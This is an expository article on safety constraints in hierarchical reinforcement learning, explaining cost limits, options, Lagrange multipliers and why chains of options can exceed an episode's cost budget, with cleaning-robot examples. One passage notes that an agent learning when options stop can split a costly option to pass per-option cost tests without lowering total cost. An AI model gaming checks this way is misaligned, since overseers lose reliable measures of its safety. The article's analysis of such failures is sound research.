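# Safety constraints in hierarchical reinforcement learning: why options can exceed a cost limit, and the proposed remedies

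## Options, cost limits and how a two-level policy runs

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent makes decisions on more than one timescale. An upper level picks a behaviour that may last for many steps, such as crossing a corridor, and a lower level chooses the individual movements. To keep such an agent safe, engineers often limit the total cost it may incur in one episode. The cost measures whatever they want to keep low, such as collisions, energy use or time spent close to people. Because the limit applies to the whole episode but the agent chooses behaviours one at a time, a sequence of behaviours can exceed the limit even if each looks acceptable alone. The terms needed to explain how this happens come from research on constrained decision problems and on temporally extended actions.

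### Rewards, costs and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that maps states to actions. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s under the current policy. Many algorithms learn values by comparing each estimate with the one that follows it. If the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, the temporal-difference error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and the algorithm adds a fraction of δ to V(s). A positive error means that the step went better than expected.

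The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal. In the definition that Berducci and Grosu (2022) use in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, each step yields a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent must

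maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over runs, the sums go over the steps t of an episode, and d is the cost limit. Reward and cost stay in separate accounts, so a policy cannot earn permission to exceed d by collecting more reward.

Discounting the cost is optional, and it loosens the limit on accidents late in the episode. At γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the sum. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but counts every unit of cost in full, which is closer to what most people mean by a budget.

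### Four different safety requirements

The CMDP limits cost on average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and there are others. For hierarchical agents, distinguishing four requirements is enough.

| Requirement | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected total cost | The average total over all runs is at most d | A cleaning robot averages no more than 20 near-contacts with people a night |
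| Limit on every single run | The total of each run is at most d | An electric car never needs more energy for a trip than its battery holds |
| Limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The average total over the worst fraction α of runs is at most d | On the worst 5% of its nights the robot averages no more than 40 near-contacts |
| State-wise constraint | A condition holds at every step | A drone never enters the airspace above a runway |

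*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, uses the car to illustrate a cumulative constraint. Keeping the average trip within the battery's capacity does not keep every trip within it, and the car could still run out of charge on a third of its trips.

An example shows how much the first three rows of the table can differ. Suppose that the limit d is 25, and that a policy incurs a cost of 10 on nine runs out of ten and 100 on the tenth. Its expected cost is 19, so it satisfies the CMDP. Its CVaR is 100 over the worst tenth of runs and 28 over the worst half, both above the limit. When α, the fraction of runs included, is 1, CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst run. A limit on every run is therefore the strictest of these constraints for a given d. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a method for that case, describes it as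 much stronger than the average and CVaR versions.

State-wise constraints, which limit the cost at each step, are not directly comparable with limits on total cost. An agent that stays below a ceiling of 1 at every step can still accumulate a cost of 100 over 200 steps, and an agent with a total limit of 25 may incur all of it in one step. A limit on expected total cost can still bound the probability of a violation if the cost is 1 for each step inside a forbidden region and 0 elsewhere. Wachi and colleagues point out that the probability of ever entering the region is then at most the expected number of steps inside it, so a policy that holds the expected count to 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of entering. The converse does not hold, since a policy that enters on one run in a hundred but stays for 50 steps has the same 1% chance of entering and an expected count of 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically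 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the cumulative and probabilistic requirements as different problems, although meeting the cumulative requirement can guarantee the probabilistic one if the cost and limit are chosen suitably.

### Options and call-and-return execution

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed options as the minimal addition that lets reinforcement learning handle extended courses of action. An option ω has three parts: an initiation set, the states where it may start; an intra-option policy, which chooses primitive actions while the option runs; and a termination condition β, the probability that the option stops in each state. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step. A higher-level policy over options, μ, selects among the options available in the current state.

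Take a robot that cleans an office floor in the evening and incurs one unit of cost for every step it spends within half a metre of a person. It has three options: vacuum the kitchen, cross the corridor, and dock at the charger. "Cross the corridor" may start at either end of the corridor. Its intra-option policy drives the robot along the wall and around obstacles. Its termination condition stops it at the meeting-room door, or in an alcove halfway along if a closed fire door blocks the way. Under call-and-return execution, the usual way to run options, an evening goes like this:

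1. The robot stands at the kitchen door. The policy over options looks at the state and picks "cross the corridor".
2. The intra-option policy picks a primitive action, say one tile forward. The environment returns a new state, a reward and a cost.
3. The termination condition gives a stopping probability for the new state. Unless the option stops, the robot goes back to step 2.
4. Once the option stops, control returns to the policy over options, which picks the next one.

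Suppose a group of people steps out of the lift when the robot is on the seventh tile. The intra-option policy may steer around them if it has learned to. But the robot cannot dock and wait until they have gone, because docking is a different option and only the upper level can select it. The upper level does not select another option until the robot reaches the meeting-room door, after incurring several more units of cost.

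Sutton and his co-authors also noted that the two levels together amount to a flat policy, one that chooses primitive actions directly, but that its choice depends on which option is running as well as on the state. The robot drives forward from a corridor tile if it is crossing, but turns back from the same tile if it is heading for the charger. A prediction of future cost from the state alone therefore has to average over the options that might be running.

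The main reason to commit to an option until it ends is that this makes learning and planning tractable. In the 1999 paper's example, a grid of four rooms with the goal in a hallway, planning with single steps extended the region of correct values by one cell per sweep, while planning with options that lead to the hallways gave correct values everywhere after two sweeps. Commitment can also reduce reward. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss in a small grid world where every step earns −1. An agent that trains and runs with full commitment has an expected return of −12. If it keeps the same policies but chooses afresh at every step, it gets −11, and if its upper level also trains for that way of running, it gets −8. They prove for two-level hierarchies that choosing afresh at every step does not lower the expected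 return, provided that the upper-level policy was optimal for the mode in which it trained. These results concern only reward, but the example of the robot by the lift hints at how commitment affects a cost limit.

Much recent work replaces the fixed set of options with subgoals. The upper level outputs a nearby target state, and a single lower-level policy takes that target as an additional input and tries to reach it. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names two well-known methods that learn both levels, HIRO and HRAC. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in their overview *Discovering Temporal Structure*, treat this scheme as a case of the options framework in which the subgoal identifies the option and determines its intra-option policy and sometimes its stopping rule. In practice an option often stops after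 a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has reached the target. For the cleaning robot, the upper level would set a spot by the meeting-room door as the target, then choose again after, say, ten steps. The discussion of option costs below also applies to subgoals.

### The cost of an option and the cost still to come

Seen from the upper level, an option is one long action of uncertain duration. Sutton and his co-authors show that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each of which runs until it stops, forms a semi-Markov decision process: a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. Three quantities describe an option ω that starts in state s. The first two are its expected discounted reward and its expected discounted cost,

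C(s, ω) = E[ c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ ],

where k is the random number of steps until the option stops. The remaining one is p(s′, k | s, ω), the probability that it stops in state s′ after exactly k steps. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023) use a constrained version of this model in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, with costs that accumulate along each option in the same way as rewards.

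From these pieces one can compute the cost-to-go, the expected cost from the present state to the end of the episode. Write K(s) for the cost-to-go when the upper level is about to choose in s, and K(s, ω) for the cost-to-go once it has chosen ω. Then

K(s, ω) = C(s, ω) + Σ γᵏ p(s′, k | s, ω) K(s′),

K(s) = Σ μ(ω | s) K(s, ω).

The sum in the upper line runs over every state s′ where the option might stop and every possible duration k. The factor γᵏ discounts the cost incurred after the option ends according to how long the option took. The sum in the lower line runs over the available options, each weighted by the probability μ(ω | s) that the upper level selects it. K is zero at the end of the episode. These are the 1999 equations for value with cost in place of reward, and the CMDP's constraint becomes K(s₀) ≤ d, where s₀ is the starting state.

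For example, suppose γ = 1 and the robot begins "cross the corridor" at the kitchen door. The crossing has an expected cost of 4. With probability 0.8 it ends at the meeting room, where the rest of the evening costs 6 on average, and with probability 0.2 it ends in the alcove, where the rest costs 1. The cost-to-go is 4 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 9. More than half of that comes from options the robot has not yet chosen, so C(s, ω) alone is a poor estimate of the total.

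The recursion is this simple only because expected costs add, whereas CVaRs generally do not. Suppose two independent options each cost 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Their expected total cost is 1 + 1 = 2. Over the worst tenth of runs, each option has a CVaR of 10, but the CVaR of their total cost is 11, not 20, because both rarely incur a cost on the same run. A designer who wants to limit CVaR over the whole episode therefore cannot calculate it exactly by adding the options' CVaRs.

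### Learning options, and putting a price on cost

The examples so far use options written by hand, but the option-critic architecture of Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) learns them, and several safe methods build on it or respond to it. The designer specifies only the number of options. The algorithm then adjusts the intra-option policies and termination conditions by gradient ascent, making small changes to their parameters in whichever direction raises the expected discounted return of the whole task. It learns the policy over options at the same time. The updates make an intra-option policy more likely to choose actions with a high estimated value. Updates to a termination condition depend on the advantage, which is the value of continuing with the present option minus the average value of choosing anew under the policy over options. Where the advantage is negative, the option becomes more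 likely to stop. Because the objective contains only reward, the algorithm favours an option that earns slightly more by brushing past people. Bacon and colleagues note that the objective can include other terms if they are additive and differentiable, and *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) adds such a term, a penalty on unpredictable outcomes.

The standard way to include a cost limit d is the Lagrange multiplier method. It replaces the constrained problem with a single objective, the expected return minus λ × (expected cost − d), where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price. The agent maximises the objective for the current λ, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward (given the same discount for both). The algorithm then updates λ to max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)), where η is a step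 size. With d = 20, a measured cost of 26 and η = 0.05, a λ of 0.5 rises to 0.8, and the net value of an option that earns 10 at a cost of 8 drops from 6 to 3.6. If the measured cost falls below 20, λ decreases again. The method is popular because it needs little new code, but λ responds only after the cost has changed, so both can oscillate during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as a widely recognised problem even with one multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from control engineering to damp it. Even with a better controller, the agent can exceed the limit while λ is settling. Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own planner. They say that the multiplier steers the search towards options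 that respect the limit in the long run, but that a guarantee at every moment requires options that keep to their own budgets.

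## How a chain of options can exceed the total cost limit

Choosing among predefined options under a cost limit is a solved problem if the designer knows each option's cost and can list all the states and options. Difficulties arise when the agent has to learn the options or their costs, or when the designer replaces the single limit on the episode with a separate condition on each option. The solved case is a useful starting point because it shows what a learning agent lacks.

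### Ready-made options with known costs

With the limit d, the upper level's semi-Markov decision process becomes a constrained semi-Markov problem. If the states and options are finite in number, a linear program solves it. Take γ = 1, and suppose that every episode ends after a finite number of options on average. The unknowns are the quantities x(s, ω), the expected number of times per episode that the upper level selects option ω in state s. If R(s, ω) and C(s, ω) are the option's expected reward and cost, the program is

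maximise Σ x(s, ω) R(s, ω)

subject to Σ x(s, ω) C(s, ω) ≤ d,

Σ x(s′, ω) = 1[s′ = s₀] + Σ p(s′ | s, ω) x(s, ω) for every non-terminal state s′, and x ≥ 0.

In the last line, the sum on the left is over options, and all other sums are over states and options. This line requires that the agent select an option in s′ exactly as often as it arrives there, counting the start of the episode as one arrival in s₀. The upper-level policy then selects ω in s with probability x(s, ω) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all options. The options' durations do not appear because, without discounting, the timing of a cost doesn't matter.

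Such programs have been studied for decades. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) lists additional constraints among the main elements of a 1970 textbook. *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* (1994) gives linear programming algorithms for actions of varying duration, but for long-run averages rather than a total per episode. *Gradual-impulsive control for continuous-time Markov decision processes with total undiscounted costs* (2021) covers undiscounted totals in continuous time, under some technical conditions.

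The best solution may choose between options at random. Suppose the cleaning robot has to cross the corridor once in an evening, with d = 10. It can cross directly, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 14, or wait for gaps between people, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 4. Crossing directly every evening would exceed the limit, so the linear program has the robot cross directly with probability 0.6 and wait otherwise. The expected cost is then exactly 10 and the expected reward is 8.4. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves for a much more general class of problems that, with N cost limits, some mixture of N + 1 stationary policies is optimal.

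Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, consider only deterministic policies, which do not choose actions at random. They regard these policies as easier to explain and more reliable in applications such as aircraft operations, but accept that the restriction makes a solution much harder to compute.

### Limits on single options add up

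The linear program limits the sum of all costs. A designer who wants to train or test options separately needs a limit for each one, but limits that look strict can still let the total go too high. If the total limit d is 10 and each option has an expected cost of at most 4, two options in a row have a combined expected cost of up to 8, but three can reach 12, which exceeds the limit.

Usually the designer does not know how many options an episode will need. Suppose that it needs two or four with equal chance, and that every option uses its whole allowance:

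| Allowance per option | Cost with two options | Cost with four options | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 3.33 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Dividing d by the maximum number of options, four, gives each option a limit of 2.5. This is safe but leaves 2.5 units unused on average, so the cleaning robot might take long detours on quiet evenings for no benefit. Dividing d by the average number of options, three, uses the whole budget on average, but episodes with four options then have a total cost of 13.33. That is acceptable only if the limit applies to the average over all episodes rather than to each episode.

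If every option's expected cost is at most b wherever it starts, the expected total is at most b times the expected number of options executed. That number depends on the policy over options and on the termination conditions, both of which may change during learning. Suppose that "cross the corridor" has an expected cost of 8 and an allowance of 4, so it fails its test. If it instead stops in the alcove halfway and the upper level starts it again, each half costs 4 and passes. The total is still 8, because the robot takes the same route past the same people. Any method that limits cost per option and also learns when options stop can meet its limits this way without reducing the total cost.

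A hierarchy is attractive because engineers can develop its high-level actions one by one, but Hong and Williams point out that under a shared limit those actions are "no longer decoupled". In their example, a robot has to leave a six-room building during a fire while keeping the total damage from the fire within a limit Δ. It knows that the hallways are clear, but each door has a 10% chance of being locked, in which case it must go round. If the robot allows itself little damage on the way to the first door, it may take a slow route even though the rest of the trip would have caused hardly any damage. If it allows a lot, later activities may have to become slower to compensate. Hong and Williams's constraint adds up the expected damage of all the activities, each weighted by its probability of being part of the evacuation, so an allowance for one activity makes sense only in relation to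 the others.

The problem is harder when both levels learn. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* lists two requirements. The upper level must assign cost thresholds that keep the combined cost of all lower-level calls within the total limit, and the lower level must maximise reward for any threshold it receives. According to the paper, existing results in constrained reinforcement learning achieve neither, so its own method does not assign thresholds. Other methods try to find a good way to divide the limit, through search or learning.

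### An acceptable average can hide bad runs

Even when the expected cost is divided correctly among options, single runs can exceed the limit. For example, an option might have a cost of 0 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. Its expected cost is 4, so running it twice has an expected total of 8, which is within a limit of 10. If the two outcomes are independent, the total is 0 on 64% of runs, 20 on 32% and 40 on 4%, so 36% of runs exceed the limit.

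Flat policies have the same weakness. The coin-tossing robot meets its limit of 10 on average but incurs a cost of 14 on six evenings out of ten. A hierarchy makes the problem worse because the upper level plans with C(s, ω), a single number for everything that might happen while the option runs. Storing each option's whole cost distribution would still not be enough. Suppose the option's cost is high when there is a party in the building, so that either both crossings cost 20 or neither does. Each option has the same distribution as before, and the expected total is still 8, but the average cost over the worst fifth of runs is 40, compared with 24 when the outcomes are independent. To distinguish these cases, the upper level needs information about how the costs of different options depend on each other.

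Counting how often runs exceed the limit reverses the ranking, because only 20% of runs exceed it when the costs coincide. A designer therefore has to decide whether frequent or severe overruns matter more. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* treats a cap on the probability of exceeding a cumulative threshold as a separate category from limits on expected cost. Both versions of the example would fail a 5% cap on that probability.

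A limit on expected cost can cap the probability of exceeding the total cost limit, but it must be much lower than the total limit itself. If costs are never negative, the probability that the total exceeds 10 is at most the expected total divided by 10 (Markov's inequality). Keeping that probability to 5% or less this way requires an expected total of at most 0.5, a twentieth of the original limit.

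Rarely used options allow the largest discrepancies. Hong and Williams weight each activity's damage by its likelihood, so the simplest upper bound they give for an activity's allocation is Δ divided by the smallest likelihood of executing it. With Δ = 10, a plan could satisfy the constraint even if a detour that the robot needs on one run in ten caused an expected damage of 100 when taken, if everything else were harmless.

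If the upper level kept track of the cost so far, it could skip the second option after a first that cost 20, and so avoid a total of 40. But the share of runs above the limit of 10 would stay at 36%, because one bad outcome is enough to exceed it. Tracking helps more when costs arrive in small amounts, provided that the upper level can act before the total exceeds the limit.

### The upper level reacts late

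Under call-and-return execution, the upper level can't choose a new option until the current one ends, so the robot may exceed its cost budget before then. Suppose an option runs for ten steps and a cost of 1 per step begins at step 3, for instance because people have stepped out of the lift. By the end of step 10, when the upper level makes its next decision, the robot has incurred 8 units. If only 5 units of budget were left at the start, the robot exceeded the budget at step 8, two steps before that decision.

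Tracking the cost more closely does not prevent the overrun. In the planner of Jamgochian and colleagues, the agent updates its cost budget after every primitive step, using the expected cost of that step, but it selects a new option only when the current one ends. To guarantee that no run exceeds the limit using the upper level alone, a designer must allow an option to start only if the remaining budget covers its worst-case cost. If the cost could begin at the first step, the worst case is 10 units, so with d = 10 the robot may cross only if it has incurred no cost so far. Shorter options need a smaller reserve. With five steps per option, the robot in the example would incur 3 units before the next decision, but the upper level would have to decide twice as often.

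An alternative is to keep long options and interrupt them. Sutton and colleagues proved that this cannot reduce the expected return if, at each step, the agent stops the current option when continuing is worth less than choosing again under the policy over options. The resulting policy is at least as good in every state, and strictly better wherever an interruption has a non-zero chance of occurring. In their example, a navigation task with seven landmarks, each option takes the agent straight to one landmark. Travelling from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts corners and needs 474, compared with 425 for the best policy in primitive actions.

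The theorem covers only one quantity, so it does not automatically protect a separate cost limit. An agent that uses a Lagrange multiplier could apply the rule to reward minus λ times cost. Suppose continuing would earn 2 at a cost of 1 and switching would earn 10 at a cost of 6. With λ = 1, the net values are 1 and 4, so the agent switches, and the expected cost rises by 5. The switch improves the penalised objective but may break a limit that the original policy met. The designer can instead compare costs-to-go and stop the option wherever K(s, ω) exceeds K(s). The theorem then applies to cost alone and guarantees that the expected cost-to-go does not rise in any state. However, this rule does not account for reward, so it could send the robot back to its charger whenever someone walks by.

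Interruption also gives up some of what made options useful:

- The estimates C(s, ω) and p(s′, k | s, ω) describe options that run to their own end. Once the agent interrupts them, these figures no longer predict what it will do.
- The agent has to evaluate its alternatives at every step. In the extreme case it switches to the best option each time and never follows any for longer than one step. Sutton and colleagues point out that options might then seem superfluous, although they still make the values quicker to compute.
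- An interrupted option does not finish where its designer intended. In another of the 1999 examples, one controller brings a moving mass to rest at position 1 and a second takes it on to position 2. Without interruption the trip takes over 200 steps. With interruption it takes 121, because the second controller takes over while the mass is still moving. If the stop at position 1 was there for safety, it is gone.

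Interrupting an option helps only if a better action is available. If the robot can get out of people's way in one step, stopping the crossing after step 3 can save most of the 8 units, but stopping in the middle of a crowd may save nothing.

### The cost of an option changes

The cost C(s, ω), treated so far as fixed for each option, depends on the state s where the option starts, and the policy over options influences which states those are. Suppose "cross the corridor" costs 4 from the kitchen end and 9 from the meeting-room end, where people gather after meetings. If nine out of ten crossings start at the kitchen end, the average cost is 4.5, which is within a limit of 5. Later the policy over options finds a better order for the rooms, and half the crossings now start at the meeting-room end. The average rises to 6.5 and exceeds the limit, although the option itself has not changed.

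Hong and Williams deal with this in their planning problem by requiring each activity's distribution of end states to equal the next activity's distribution of starting states. A stricter remedy is to judge each option by its worst starting state, as *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) does for the probability that a subtask succeeds. The same test for cost would assign the crossing a cost of 9 and reject it, no matter how rarely it starts from the busy end.

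If the lower level is still learning, the cost from a given starting state changes too. Agents commonly train on past experience stored in a replay buffer, but those outcomes come from earlier versions of the lower-level policy. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studies this effect for rewards and gives the example of two lower-level policies that reach the same subgoal with accumulated rewards of 1 and 10. The same effect on costs can lead an agent to exceed its limit. Suppose that 80% of the stored crossings cost 4 and the most recent 20% cost 7, because the robot has learned to drive faster and closer to people. The average in the buffer is 4.6, so two crossings seem to cost 9.2 and fit within a limit of 10, but they now cost 14. If instead the early policy was clumsy and the present one is careful, the average can overestimate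 the cost, and the upper level then avoids crossings that would fit within the limit.

The two standard corrections do not work very well for costs. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) replaces the intended subgoal in a stored record with the state the agent reached. Liu and Jing explain that this is valid only if the upper level's reward does not depend on the path taken, but the cost of walking or driving somewhere almost always does. HIRO replaces the subgoal with one that would make the current lower-level policy likely to take the recorded actions. This preserves the accumulated reward, but the update then trains the value of the substitute and does not directly correct the value of the subgoal the upper level originally chose.

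In a given state, the environment responds to a given primitive action in the same way whichever subgoal the agent was pursuing, and Liu and Jing's own method relies on this. They learn values for single actions, together with the number of steps left until the next upper-level decision, and use these to calculate what a chosen subgoal is worth under the current lower-level policy. On a task where a simulated ant manipulates an object and must cross a gap, their method succeeded in 32.8% of episodes and their implementation of HIRO in 9.6%, over five paired training runs. On a pushing task the rates were 14.0% and 0.0%, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. These experiments contain no cost limit, but they suggest that outdated estimates are a practical problem for the upper level. An estimate of cost learned from the same buffer would have the same fault.

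The simplest solution is to train the options first and then freeze them. Klissarov and colleagues note that learning any component of a hierarchy changes the learning problem for the others, and that researchers often begin with a phase in which the upper level picks options uniformly at random. Freezing the options after this phase restores the easy case, in which the options are fixed. Costs measured during the random phase may still differ from the final costs, because a random upper level starts the options from different states than the final one will.

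### A safe subgoal with an unsafe route

When the upper level sets subgoals, checking that a subgoal is safe does not ensure that the route to it is safe. Suppose the subgoal is a tile six steps ahead with nobody near it, but three tiles on the direct route lie within half a metre of people. The subgoal has a cost of 0, but the direct route has a cost of 3. A ten-step detour has a cost of 0. The lower level's reward is usually the negative distance to the subgoal at each step, which favours the direct route and includes no term for cost.

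Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) ran into a version of this problem while developing ITES, the method in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to predict whether a subgoal is safe and steered the upper level towards subgoals with high predicted safety. This was not enough, because the upper level could learn to pick targets in safe regions that the lower level could not feasibly reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. They also mention a robot that accelerates too much on its way to a safe target, where the danger comes from how the robot drives, not from its route.

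Placing subgoals closer together reduces the difference between the cost at the target and the cost along the route. The difference disappears only when each subgoal is one step away, and then the upper level decides at every step, as a flat policy does. Otherwise, either the upper level needs an estimate of the cost of the trip, C(s, g), in addition to the cost at the target g, or the lower level has to avoid costs itself. However, a lower level that swerves to avoid people may run out of time before it reaches the subgoal, so the next trip starts from a place that the upper level did not plan for. ITES combines both defences, and its experiments give some evidence of how much each one helps.

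### A safe policy that no sequence of options can produce

The difficulties so far concern how an agent estimates or controls the cost of its options, but the options themselves can also limit what it achieves. Sutton and colleagues observe that even the best use of a given set of options may earn a lower return than a flat policy could. In their grid of four rooms, planning with only the options that lead to hallways can never completely solve a task whose goal is in the middle of a room.

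The same holds for cost, but the result is worse because the robot may have no way to stay within the limit. Suppose that it has to cross the corridor three times, and that its only crossing option drives past the lift without waiting and costs 4. The total is 12, above the limit of 10. A flat policy could pause at the corner until the lift doors close, at a cost of 1 per crossing and 3 in all. That would be safe, but no policy over the available options can do it. Randomising does not help either, because an average of totals that are all above 10 is also above 10.

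Solving a linear program shows that such a problem has no solution, but this is harder to see with a learning agent that uses a Lagrange multiplier. If the measured cost stays at 12, with a limit of 10 and a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.1 at every update and never settles. An engineer might mistake this for slow learning and wait, or tune the step size, when the agent needs another option to choose from.

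Adding every primitive action to the set of options removes the restriction, because the upper level can then reproduce any flat policy. Jamgochian and colleagues allow for this in their framework. The drawback is that the upper level again makes at least some of its decisions one step at a time. Sutton and colleagues tested options together with primitive actions on the task with the goal in the middle of a room. Planning advanced cell by cell until it reached a hallway and room by room after that, and the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth sweep. A designer with some knowledge of the task could get most of the benefit by adding just one option, "wait here for one step".

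### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

In the introduction to the journal version of Safe Option-Critic, Jain and colleagues write that, "to simplify", if every subpart of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, then the entire hierarchy is automatically safe. They present their method as a first step in this direction. It handles safety within each option, through the intra-option policy, and chooses the next option by ordinary expected return. The claim would make most of these difficulties irrelevant if it were true, but that depends on the kind of safety condition.

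Under state-wise constraints, a chain of safe options is safe if each option also ends where the next can safely start. Suppose each option has a set of starting states from which it visits only safe states until it stops, and it stops only in states that belong to the starting set of every option the upper level might choose next. The first option starts inside its set, so every state it visits is safe and the next option also starts inside its set. By induction, the whole run is safe, regardless of the chain's length or the order of the options.

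The condition on where options end is essential. For example, one option might drive the robot along the corridor at full speed and end one tile short of the stairs, while another vacuums the landing and is safe if the robot starts at rest. Each is safe from the states in which an engineer would test it, but when they run in sequence, the robot goes over the edge before it can brake. Jain and colleagues assume that every option can start in any state, so in their setting a safe option would have to be safe from every state in which another option might end, including at full speed beside the stairs.

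Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) build a framework around such a condition in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*. Each option has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. They call a collection of options composable if, for every pair, either all or none of one option's exit states are entry states of the other. The same options can therefore follow an option whichever exit state it finishes in. One of their examples is a labyrinth in which each option navigates one room, and touching the lava in some rooms ends the task in failure. They prove that if every option meets its own specification, the options can be combined so that the system meets the specification for the whole task.

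The guaranteed probability of success is lower for a chain of options than for each option alone. Each option must reach its exit within the time limit with probability at least p from every entry state. In a chain of five options with p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, just above the 0.95 that the labyrinth task requires. With ten options it falls to about 0.904, and each option would need a probability of about 0.995 to restore 0.95. The more options a chain has, the more reliable each one must be to meet the same overall requirement. Neary and colleagues therefore derive the requirement for each option from a model of the whole task, and revise the requirements if training shows that an option cannot meet them. Their result strongly supports modular design, but the safety of the whole system depends on this calculation as well as on the quality of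 each option.

A chain of options can exceed a cumulative limit even when each option respects it. Suppose the limit d is 10 and each option always costs exactly 6, whatever its starting state. Each option stays within the limit, but two in a row cost 12. The induction fails because the state in which the first option stops does not record that 6 units have already been used. Limiting each option also fails to limit the chain when the quantity is the unpredictability of outcomes, which Jain and colleagues want to keep small. If two options yield independent rewards with a variance of 64 each, the variance of their sum is 128.

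Adding the remaining budget to the state repairs the argument. Keeping that budget nonnegative is then a state-wise constraint, and an option may start only if its worst-case cost fits within what remains. *Saute RL* tracks the budget in this way for flat policies. If a crossing has a worst-case cost of 6, a robot with 10 units left may cross once, but not again with the remaining 4. It then needs a safe option, such as docking at no cost, to continue the chain. However, an engineer can no longer certify the crossing as safe by testing it in isolation, because the same crossing, with the same policy and the same people in the corridor, is permissible early in the evening and forbidden later, when too little budget remains.

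The robot can also stay within the total limit while using an option that exceeds it by itself. If the limit is 10 and the robot needs an option with an expected cost of 20 on one evening in ten, that option adds only 2 to the expected total. Requiring every option to satisfy the limit by itself would forbid this option but still allow some sequences that exceed the limit, such as the two crossings at 6 each.

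## Safe Option-Critic and the penalty on unpredictable outcomes

Safe Option-Critic treats predictable behaviour as safe. Jain and colleagues had in mind fields such as finance, medicine and industrial automation, where a good average return is not enough if results vary widely from run to run. Their method subtracts a penalty for unpredictability from the expected return that option-critic maximises. It has no separate cost signal and no limit d, so it solves a different problem from the CMDP.

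### Controllability

The penalty uses the temporal-difference error δ, the difference between what a step delivered and what the agent expected. Where outcomes are reliable, the errors shrink as the agent learns. Where outcomes depend on chance, large errors persist however long it trains. Jain and colleagues adapt an idea from earlier work by Gehring and Precup and define the controllability of a state s and option ω as

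C(s, ω) = −Var[δ | s, ω] = −E[δ² | s, ω].

The two expressions agree because the average error is zero once the value estimates are correct. Controllability is never positive, and it is zero when the step has no uncertainty. If an option's errors are +3 and −3 with equal chance, its controllability C is −9.

The agent maximises

J = E[Q(s₀, ω₀) + ψ C(s₀, ω₀)],

where Q(s₀, ω₀) is the expected return after starting in state s₀ with option ω₀, and the average is over the possible starting pairs. The designer sets the weight ψ. With ψ = 0 this is the ordinary option-critic objective. With ψ = 0.1, errors of ±3 cost 0.9, so the agent would accept up to 0.9 less expected return to get rid of them.

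Jain and colleagues mention that one could treat this as a constrained problem with a bound on controllability, but they decided against it because the bound would require assumptions about the environment or a value chosen by the user. So ψ stays fixed during training, unlike a Lagrange multiplier.

### Which parts of the agent change

The gradient for the intra-option policies, with parameters θ, is

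∂J/∂θ = (the option-critic gradient) − ψ Σₐ [∂π(a | s₀, ω₀)/∂θ] δ(s₀, ω₀, a)².

The option-critic part covers every state and option in the episode, while the penalty applies only to the first decision. The penalty makes an action less likely in s₀ if that action has a larger squared error than the alternatives. If all the actions have the same squared error, the penalty has no effect, because the action probabilities must sum to one.

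The agent's other two parts, the termination conditions and the policy over options, get no safety term. According to the derivation, the penalty does not depend on the termination conditions, so their update is unchanged. The policy over options still chooses by expected return, on the assumption that safety is handled within each option.

That assumption is too strong when an option cannot be made predictable. Suppose one option has an expected return of 10 and an average squared error of 100, and another always returns 9. With ψ = 0.1, their contributions to J are 0 and 9, but the upper level ranks the noisy option higher because its expected return is higher. The penalty can change how the agent carries out that option, but it does not directly make the upper level less likely to choose it.

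In the version for small problems, where the agent stores its estimates in a table, an episode runs as follows:

1. The agent picks an option and a first action, observes the reward and next state, and computes δ. It stores the action and the value of δ².
2. It updates its value estimates, then makes the action it has just taken more or less likely according to its advantage over the option's average.
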